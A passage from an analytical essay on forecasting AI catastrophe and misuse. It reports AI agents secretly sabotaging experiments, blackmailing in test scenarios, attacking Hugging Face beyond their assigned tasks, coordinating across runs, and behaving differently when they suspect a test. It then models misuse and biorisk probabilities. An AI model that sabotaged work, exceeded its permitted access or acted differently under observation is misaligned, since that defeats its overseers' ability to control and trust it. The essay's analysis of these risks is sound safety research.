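If researchers knew in which runs the model suspected a test, they could correct for that suspicion with Pearl and Bareinboim's formula. In practice, they see only whether the model mentions the possibility. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference much too small to show an effect. Lynch and colleagues add that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. If a model recognizes every test, there are no runs from which to estimate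 how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The formula requires that estimate, and running the same test more often would not provide it.

A model that recognises a test could bias the results in either direction, which weakens both reassuring and alarming results as evidence. Carlsmith worries about models that behave well in tests so that people will deploy them. But a model that takes a scenario for fiction may misbehave because it thinks nobody will get hurt, in which case tests exaggerate the danger. AISI doesn't know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed that they were in a fictional test.

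Thorstad's own evidence shows how a result from conversation can fail to carry over to action. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable systems won't pursue a badly worded goal to absurd lengths, unlike the simple agents in older experiments. (One of those agents, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head.) But according to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude 4's training had also been adequate for conversations, and then proved inadequate when the model had to act. At OpenAI, agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

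### From present systems to more capable ones

An extrapolation to more capable systems has to address separately whether they will be more inclined to misbehave and how much more harm they could do if they were.

The evidence on inclination is mixed. Among the seven smaller models, the two largest blackmailed less often than two much smaller ones. The leading models of 2025 had rates of roughly 80% to 96% in the same scenario, far above any of the seven, yet later and more capable Claude models no longer blackmail. Capability alone could hardly explain this rise and fall, so how developers train a model evidently matters a great deal. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's runs might also come from training, or from differences in ability, and the counts aren't enough to separate the two.

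Thorstad expects that AI systems, like people, will have fewer misplaced goals as they learn from a wider range of situations. The training experiments partly support this, especially because training material worked even when it bore little resemblance to the tests. But the experiments involved models that people could still observe and correct, so they cover only the period that Yudkowsky and Soares call "before".

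The second question is less in doubt, because a more capable agent with the same tendency has more ways to act on it. AISI had long given its agents open internet access, and says it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. Its agents may always have tended to look for unintended routes, and the newer ones were able to find some. A low rate of misbehaviour in a weak model may therefore partly reflect a lack of opportunity.

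Nobody has run an experiment on AI systems far more capable than people, so a forecaster can transport causal findings to them only with a theory of how behaviour changes with capability. Instrumental convergence is such a theory, and on Tarsney's account it is most predictive under the conditions for which there are no data. It is therefore useful if true, but hard to check in advance.

### From a breach to an irrecoverable loss

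The incidents of July 2026 fall far short of the great damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise and the permanent loss of power in his fifth. They are more relevant to the fourth premise than to the fifth.

AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and has found no evidence of lasting harm. None of its agents tried to break out of the isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems. At OpenAI, activity declined once many of the agents' runs had ended. An irreversible loss of control would require agents to keep going after people tried to stop them, and neither report describes that.

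One possible reason is that the agents had only short-term goals. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent that maximizes only its next reward has no reason to prefer a room with more options, because it will never use them. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to finish today's task gains little from resources it could use next year. The law of instrumental convergence is therefore much stronger for agents with long-term goals, and we can't infer from the incidents how such agents would behave.

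A short task is not complete protection, though, because a project can outlast each of the agents working on it. One of AISI's agents left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used what they found. One of OpenAI's agents took over a leading role from an earlier agent with the same task. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

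Even a serious breach would provide little evidence about the later transitions that Sienicki and Sienicki list on the path to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Suppose the incidents persuaded a forecaster to raise her probability of a breach in the coming years from 30% to 90%. If she still thinks a breach has a 1% chance of leading to an irrecoverable loss, her estimate of that loss by this route triples from 0.3% to 0.9%, but nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the 1% figure.

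Part of the sceptics' argument against the catastrophic scenarios became hard to maintain within a year of the end of 2025. Until then, they could argue that decades of speculation about superintelligence had produced none of the phenomena these scenarios require, which they listed as sustained self-improvement by AI systems, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that people can't correct. Then hundreds of agents worked out how they thought their evaluators would judge them, divided the work among themselves and carried on for days with a plan nobody had given them. One can dispute whether that counts as "strategic awareness", but the systems were not the narrow tools the sceptics described.

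The two incidents provide no evidence of sustained self-improvement, and nobody died in them. They also do not show that misalignment is impossible to correct. Training has greatly reduced the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers know how to measure, which is some evidence that misalignment can be corrected. It is much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that appears only when a model puts a very low probability on being tested.

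## Misuse: small chances repeated many times

Misuse could cause a catastrophe even if AI systems never acted against their users' wishes, because one person with the right help from an AI might be enough. Almost nobody wants to kill thousands of strangers. If a forecaster predicted for each person that they would never do it, nearly all of those predictions would be right, but someone still might do it.

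### At least one

Suppose that each of n people has the same small probability p of carrying out a catastrophic attack this year, and that they act independently. Each of them doesn't do it with probability 1 − p, so none of them does it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one attack is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10,000 people each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Multiplying 10,000 by 1 in 100,000 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with two attacks twice.

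| People with a 1 in 100,000 chance each | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

AI could move the world to the lower rows of this table by giving more people the ability to attack. But the result is only as accurate as the estimate of p. If each of the 10,000 people had a 1 in a million chance instead, the yearly risk would be 1%, and psychologists could not tell the two populations apart by interviewing them.

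### Risks that last for years

The same arithmetic applies to years as to people. A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability of getting through T years without the event is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

With a constant rate of 1% a year, the probability of a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

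Now suppose that nobody knows the rate, and that it is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the probability of a catastrophe within a century is only 43%, half of the 87% that a rate of 2% would give. That probability can never exceed 50%, however long the period. Each year without a catastrophe is also evidence that the rate is zero, and after a century without one, the probability that it is zero has risen from 50% to 88%.

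The rate may also fall. If it starts at 1% and drops by a tenth each year, the yearly rates add up to

0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1,

and the probability that the catastrophe ever happens is about 10%. (The exact figure is 9.5%.)

Whether a catastrophe is certain in the long run depends on this sum. Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), the probability of surviving T years is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + h_T)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum stays finite and no year has a rate of 100%, there is some chance of surviving forever.

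Even if the sum of the yearly rates grows without limit, catastrophe may take a very long time to become likely. If the rate is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, catastrophe is certain eventually, but its probability takes about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%. A forecast with a deadline needs the sum to be large enough by that date. For a 95% probability, the small yearly rates must add up to about 3, which takes roughly 300 years at a constant 1% a year.

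### Is nuclear war inevitable?

Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for his work on cryptography, applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. In *Nuclear War*, he compares deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with one bullet in a 600-chamber revolver has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and might live for several years. Adding chambers would delay the death but not prevent it. Hellman thinks that every small war, false alarm and stray missile is like another pull of the trigger, and that over a century these small chances make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

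In *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he later estimated the risk from one route to nuclear war, a crisis involving Cuba. He estimated that events that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 6% a year, that 33% of them lead to a major crisis, and that 10% to 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives 0.2% to 1% a year, or 18% to 63% over a century if nothing changes, which is alarming for a single route but not near-certainty.

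In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman suggests that the risk of a full-scale nuclear war by any route is about 1% a year, meaning anything from 0.3% to 3%. Over a century, that amounts to a 26% to 95% chance of war. He rejects 10% a year because the chance of surviving sixty years at that rate would be less than 1 in 500. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. The first argument uses evidence, but the second only restates the low estimate in a form that many people find hard to believe. Hellman does report that most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally asked agreed with him. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he grants that nobody can tell a risk of 1% a year from one of 2%.

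Hellman accepts that the risk of nuclear war has varied greatly, peaking during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares it to a game of Russian roulette in which the world used to pull the trigger once every fifteen years but has pulled it once a year since Russia invaded Ukraine. He still prefers a constant rate for forecasting because nobody can tell when the next crisis will come.

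This is a good reason if crises come and go at random. A forecaster who expects one year in ten to be dangerous, without knowing which, gets the right answer by using the average rate every year. But if the rate might change permanently, using the average gives too high a probability over a long period, as it does when the rate could be either 0 or 2%.

The political scientist Joseph Nye argues that people can reduce the yearly probability of nuclear war. In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (2022), he quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability is 1% this year and people reduce it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the probability for all time is 5%. Defence Connect's *Is nuclear war a ‘mathematical certainty’?* also reports Nye's arguments that a limited accidental conflict might prompt people to make a larger war less likely,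 and that circumstances are more likely to change over a longer period.

Reducing the risk every year isn't always enough to keep war from becoming certain eventually, however. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, found that the eventual probability stays below 1 if the yearly risk falls by a constant proportion, but goes to 1 if that proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% in the first year, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third and so on. It will never drop below about 0.36%, so war is certain in the end.

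So Hellman's conclusion is right if, as he assumes, the world continues on its present course. He doesn't think the world has to stay on that course, since he wrote to persuade people to give up what he calls the mentality of war. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* states the condition more carefully, saying that nuclear war is nearly certain over enough years if its yearly likelihood does not decrease. A forecast also needs a probability that governments will fail to reduce the risk, which Hellman's argument doesn't provide.

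### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all countries to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they badly harmed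 themselves by doing so. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half lasting over a decade.

The hypothesis is a probabilistic causal law that states its background conditions. Bostrom points out that it doesn't imply civilization is doomed, because the world could stop developing the technology or establish much stronger policing and global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

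Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes", a scenario in which physicists discover in the 1930s that anyone can make an atomic bomb with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, out of hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion or just to see what would happen. He says this almost follows from the law of large numbers, given a small but appreciable chance that any randomly chosen person would want to do it.

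The arithmetic supports him in this case. If a billion people could make the bomb and one in a million would use it, the expected number of attacks is 1,000. Even if he overestimated the share who would use it tenfold, the expected number would be about 100. But the result depends on the ability being nearly universal. If only 10,000 people could make the bomb, the same rate would give a 1% chance of a single attack, and hundreds of attacks would be practically impossible.

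The more destructive a weapon is, the fewer attackers it takes to cause devastation. Bostrom also imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. He thinks civilization would then probably be destroyed within a few years, and notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Two such groups within a few decades are some evidence that the motive exists, but not that several capable groups would try within a few years. If one group succeeded every hundred years on average, the weapon would be very dangerous, but devastation would not be "extremely likely" soon.

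The probability of devastation also depends on how long the danger lasts. Bostrom says that vulnerabilities can close, for example when someone invents an affordable defence. If the hazard rate is 10% a year and the defence takes five years to arrive, the probability of devastation is 41%. The hypothesis would be true of this weapon only if the rate were higher or the defence took longer.

Some of Bostrom's vulnerabilities don't depend on rare motives. In one, a new technology lets the nuclear power that strikes first survive almost unharmed, so ordinary fear might be enough to start a war. In another, the climate is far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and billions of people cause a disaster by driving cars. Counting people with rare motives is little help in estimating the risk in cases like these, because the danger comes from incentives that most people share.

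### Attackers who influence one another

The formula for the probability of at least one attack assumes attackers act independently, but often they won't. A flaw in one popular AI model's safeguards could help thousands of people in the same month, just as a flaw in widely used software exposes thousands of companies to the same cyberattack. Bostrom expects copycats after the first attack with an easily made bomb, because everybody would then know it was possible.

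Suppose again that 10,000 people each have an average chance of 1 in 100,000 per year. The table compares a world where the chance is the same every year with two worlds where it is zero except in occasional bad years.

| When people can attack | Chance each in those years | At least one attack in a given year | Five or more attacks in a given year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every year | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | less than 1 in 10 million |
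| One year in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 6.3% | 0.04% |
| One year in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The expected number of attacks is the same in each row. When attacks cluster, a year with at least one is less likely, but a year with many is far more likely. Correlation therefore reduces the risk of a catastrophe that needs only one attacker, such as the release of a pathogen that kills billions. It greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe that needs many, such as the simultaneous failure of several countries' power grids. It also makes a quiet decade less reassuring, since most decades would be quiet even if the next bad year were going to bring many attacks.

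Defences may improve with each attempt. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the chance for the next one. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds then stays below 19%, however many there are. Without learning, at least one of fifty attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Software suits this kind of learning because a company that discovers how an attack worked can send the same repair to all its customers. But attackers learn too, and if AI helps them find new flaws as fast as it helps defenders repair old ones, the chance per attempt may not fall. Defenders also can't learn from an attack that destroys civilization the first time it works, so they have to learn from failed attempts and smaller attacks.

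### From a thousand queries to millions

For AI to contribute to a biological attack, a model has to give somebody dangerous help, the help has to make that person more capable, and the person has to use it without being stopped. Different evidence bears on each step.

Developers test the first step by asking a model dangerous questions. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries, a test with 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in a million queries is 63%. Companies' models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

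Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict such failures before they happen. A model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If one person sends each of n queries once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n).

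This is the earlier formula with a different probability for each query. A few unusually effective queries often account for most of the risk, and a small test probably won't include them.

Jones and colleagues estimate the highest elicitation probability in a large set of queries from how it grows with the number of queries in a smaller test. Suppose the best of 100 queries has a chance of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the best of 1,000 has a chance of one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). Ten times as many queries have reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Their method assumes that each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third. The best of 10,000 queries would then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of 0.2%, and the best of 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or a chance of 1.7%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They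 justify the assumption with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

They tried this on queries about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using another model to write 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

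These are impressive results for such small samples, but they assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. This is another problem of transporting a result to a new setting. The simulated attackers also didn't adapt, whereas a real attacker can try something different after a refusal or copy a trick published after the test. Most of these experiments also measured how likely the model was to produce a particular answer or keyword, such as "bleach" in reply to a question about chlorine gas, and such an answer isn't nearly enough to make a weapon.

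### Does the help make novices capable?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the second step in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet only or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received equipment and goals, but no instructions.

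The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval includes both a reduction to about a quarter and an increase of more than two and a half times, so this result is not evidence that AI makes no difference. With a success rate this low, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

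Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though this difference could also be due to chance. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences.

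The trial is evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about later models, which are considerably more capable. It also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to hide, so it tested their skill but not their ability to get a laboratory or avoid detection, which a real attacker would also need.

### Intent without skill

A forecaster needs to know how many people have both the wish and the ability to cause mass death. Some people have had only the wish, such as the members of Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction (Righetti 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*) but failed in its attempts at biological weapons. Many biologists have the ability but don't want to hurt anyone. If people with the ability have different motives from people without it, the forecaster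 can't get the number by multiplying the share of people with the wish by the share with the ability.

Righetti's model estimates the yearly risk that one person, or a group of up to five, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It divides people into laboratory biologists with doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. For each group, it estimates how many could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, and how many would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by a 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic.

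He compares the present with a future in which AI produces satisfactory attack plans and enables an extra 10% of the science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

| | Baseline | With the AI capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who could make a virus without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
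| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not laboratory biologists, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. He estimates that about 0.3 in a million of the biologists would try in a given year, compared with 0.06 in a million of the graduates even with AI's help.

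The ranges matter more than the central figures. Righetti is 90% confident that the risk with AI is between 0.15% and 13% a year. If the rate stayed constant, the risk over a decade would be between 1.5% and 75%. The estimates also apply only if AI has the stated capabilities and no new safeguards are added. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models of mid-2025 came close to providing those capabilities, since a slightly smaller share of novices completed the core tasks with AI than without it.

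The model covers only one kind of attack, so Righetti suggests treating its estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities. States and larger groups might do more damage. A similar model of cyberattacks would have to count both people with skill and intent and targets that share the same weaknesses, and one attacker might strike many times. Records of ordinary intrusions could help estimate how often attackers get in, but not how often a break-in would lead to millions of deaths.

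### What forecasters expect

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% on the condition that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems by early 2026.

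Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Anyone whose conditional prediction was 1.5%, and who learned nothing else relevant, should have raised their forecast to 1.5%.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that forecasters in general did not end up at that estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters and experts before they learned the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, and 65 of them again afterwards. Among those 65, the median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% before and 0.2% after. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of the event, so they don't show that anyone was inconsistent. One possible explanation is that experts had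 treated the condition in the question, success on the virology test, as a proxy for the cause they had in mind, which was AI's ability to help people in the laboratory. If so, success on the test without much success in the laboratory should worry them less.

The trial's results surprised most of the forecasters. They had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and 12% of those without it. The virologists' predictions, 40% and 30%, were the least accurate.

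Parry and colleagues also asked what people would think if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Making novices five times as successful can raise the total risk by much less, because the definition also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by experts and states, who don't need help as novices do. For example, if novices accounted for 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points, multiplying their part by five and leaving the rest unchanged would give 0.7%.

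Safeguards made nearly as much difference to the forecasts as capabilities did. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Over ten years at those constant rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

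## Future knowledge, human choice and forecasts that change behaviour

The experts estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic with and without better safeguards. Their estimates don't predict whether people will decide to adopt the safeguards, and the risk may also depend on drugs or weapons that nobody has invented yet. Some philosophers think this dependence on future decisions and inventions makes any long-range forecast of human history worthless, however good the conditional predictions behind it are.

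### Popper's case against prophecy

Karl Popper argued for this view mainly against Marxists, who claimed to have shown scientifically that socialism would replace capitalism. He pointed out that scientific predictions are usually conditional. A physicist can predict that a boiler will explode under certain conditions. An economist can predict that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody punishes illegal traders. Scientists can drop the "if" when they know the condition holds, as when a doctor diagnoses scarlet fever and predicts a rash.

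The doctor's reasoning has the same form as the argument from premises (1) and (2) to a catastrophe, except that it leaves out "probably". So Popper did not object to unconditional forecasts in themselves. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that long-term ones are possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is one, because empty space protects the planets from outside disturbance, so astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance. Societies keep changing in unprecedented ways. Popper allowed that new tyrannies tend to arise in similar ways and that historians can foresee them to a limited degree, but he denied that anyone could predict revolutions as astronomers predict eclipses.

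Popper's requirement is too strict for forecasts that claim only a probability. Insurers estimate fairly well how many of their customers will die next year, although medicine and diets keep changing. They can do this because they look only a year ahead and have many cases to learn from. Someone who forecasts a single event within a century has neither advantage, so Popper's doubts apply much more strongly to that kind of forecast.

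He also accused his opponents of mistaking trends for laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and may reverse when the conditions behind it change. For example, on Bengio and colleagues' figures, the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete roughly tripled in length within a year, to about half an hour of human work. Five more years of tripling would bring that to about 120 hours, but the growth has depended on companies buying more chips and researchers finding better training methods, among other things, and these may not continue.

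A forecaster who knows what drives the trend can turn it into a conditional prediction, such as "if spending and research continue at this pace, agents will complete week-long tasks by a certain year." She must then estimate how long that pace will last. Popper's criticism applies to a defender of premise (2) who extends the trend without making this estimate.

### Discoveries that nobody has made

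In his other, more ambitious argument, Popper claimed that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He supported the claim about knowledge by arguing that no predictor can predict its own future results. If a society could work out today what its scientists will discover in 2050, it would already have made the discovery.

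Popper ruled out only the prediction of historical developments, to the extent that new knowledge might influence them. He thought that economists, for instance, could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under certain conditions.

The physicist David Deutsch uses the argument against forecasts of human extinction. When Walker asked him in *Against Bayesianism* why the future of civilization is unpredictable in principle, Deutsch gave the example of someone in 1900 forecasting energy production. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. Even if he had somehow known about it, he might have predicted no global warming, because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

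Deutsch calls a statement about the future a prediction if a good explanation supports it, and a prophecy if not. He accepts calculations of the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because astronomers understand how those rocks move. He rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, even as a rough guide to which risks deserve attention.

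Some of Deutsch's followers apply this to AI. Brett Hall has criticized *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. These critics think later dates would not help, because the scenario would still assume that certain discoveries will be made. They also think that building a machine that can create new explanations, as people do, would require a philosophical breakthrough that no amount of computing power can replace.

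### What follows from not knowing

Knowledge influences history, as Popper claimed, but it influences some things more than others. Deutsch is willing to predict the orbit of Mars, although people might one day learn how to move the planet and decide to, because human circumstances would have to change enormously first. By contrast, human knowledge already affects the Earth's atmosphere. AI is more like the atmosphere than like Mars, because both the dangerous systems and the defences against them would come from research. To support their easy call, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to argue that nothing people are likely to learn in time would change the outcome.

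His claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is true of the content of future knowledge. A mathematician who could state next year's proof would already have it. But she can estimate without contradiction how likely it is that somebody will prove a certain conjecture within ten years, because the estimate doesn't contain the proof. A drug company likewise estimates its chances of success when it decides how many trials to pay for, before it knows which drugs will work.

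For AI, it may matter more which of two discoveries comes first than what either consists of. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that someone learns how to build a system capable of destroying humanity, and a 10% chance that someone learns how to make such systems safe, and that the two are independent. In any given year, neither happens with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so at least one happens with probability 0.145. The probability that safety comes first is

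(0.10 × 0.95) / 0.145 = 66%,

and the probability that danger comes first is (0.05 × 0.90) / 0.145 = 31%. (In the other 3% of cases, both come in the same year.) If the yearly chance of the safety discovery is only 3%, the probability that it comes first falls to 36%.

The calculation requires no knowledge of how either discovery would work, but it does require the yearly chances, and Deutsch could fairly ask where they come from. He thinks probabilities apply only where we can explain the process that produces the outcomes, as we can for a shuffled pack of cards. This is a more serious objection than the charge of contradiction, because nobody has a well-tested theory of how quickly researchers solve problems of this kind. However, it is an objection about weak evidence, which is a reason to give a wide range of probabilities but does not prove that 1% and 99% are equally reasonable.

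The unpredictability of future knowledge makes history unpredictable only if predicting history means saying with certainty what will happen. A probabilistic forecast can allow for discoveries that would make an outcome more or less likely. In Deutsch's example, a careful forecaster in 1900 could have assigned some probability to the discovery of a new source of energy, even though she couldn't have described it.

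Deutsch's standards also don't rule out premise (1). It is a conditional prediction, and its supporters offer an explanation based on what training does to AI systems and why power is useful for most goals. Deutsch's test is whether that explanation is a good one, which was already at issue in earlier objections to it.

### The same argument against optimism

If nobody can foresee discoveries, nobody can foresee that helpful ones will arrive in time to save us, or that dangerous ones won't arrive. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. People who claim that machines can't become dangerous without a philosophical breakthrough, and that no breakthrough is coming, are making the same kind of forecast about future knowledge.

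Deutsch accepts the general point. When Walker asked him about a passage in one of his books that seemed to promise an end to ageing within a few lifetimes, he replied that claiming humans will solve the problem within a certain number of years would be a mistake, because that would be prophecy. He could say only that no known law of biology or physics rules out a solution. Some of his followers are less careful, and expect AI to make the future richer and safer, with no long-term unemployment.

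Deutsch thinks Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn is mistaken, because every white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones. He argues that fundamental knowledge protects people even from dangers they haven't thought of, so society should make discoveries faster, not more slowly. He adds that many civilizations died for lack of a little knowledge about hygiene or irrigation, but none died from too much science. In his view, a few people might work on ways to destroy civilization, but far more could work on countermeasures.

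This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that slowing research is automatically safe, since a slower world would also wait longer for vaccines. But some discoveries make earlier ones more dangerous. The discovery of nuclear fission turned uranium, previously used to colour glass, into bomb material. And until recently no civilization had the science to destroy itself, so past collapses are weak evidence about a civilization that does. Deutsch generally distrusts reasoning from frequencies, and he offers the record partly to answer people who reason that way. To show that future knowledge will help defenders more than attackers, he would need to know something about its content.

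### Choice as a variable

Like future discoveries, future choices can be unknown without making conditional predictions impossible. Suppose a government is considering three policies on powerful AI, and that the evidence supports these figures:

| Policy | P(K given the policy) | Observer's probability that the government chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on as now | 30% | 50% |
| Require strict testing | 12% | 40% |
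| Halt development | 2% | 10% |

An observer who has to make a forecast takes a weighted average:

0.5 × 30% + 0.4 × 12% + 0.1 × 2% = 20%.

The ministers need the column that compares the policies rather than this number. That column is the same however likely they are to halt development. If they decide to halt it, the forecast falls from 20% to 2%, but none of the three conditional predictions changes. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that someone who is deciding what to do shouldn't assign probabilities to her own options. On their view, only observers should use the last column.

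The ministers would be wrong to treat 20% as a fact they have to accept, as a fatalist would. The observer would also be wrong to assume that the ministers will choose the safest policy just because they can.

The ministers' figures should also be for the risk of catastrophe if they ordered each policy. As with a release, that risk can differ from the risk when the same policy is only observed. If governments usually halt development only after systems have escaped, a catastrophe might follow 10% of halts, even though a halt ordered today would leave a risk of only 2%.

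### Checkpoints for intervention

Many people are confident about AI because they expect humanity to have several chances to stop a disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is simply not to build one. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that a machine was trying to wipe them out and turn it off. (By 2023 he thought that AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.) Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn such remarks into an explicit argument:

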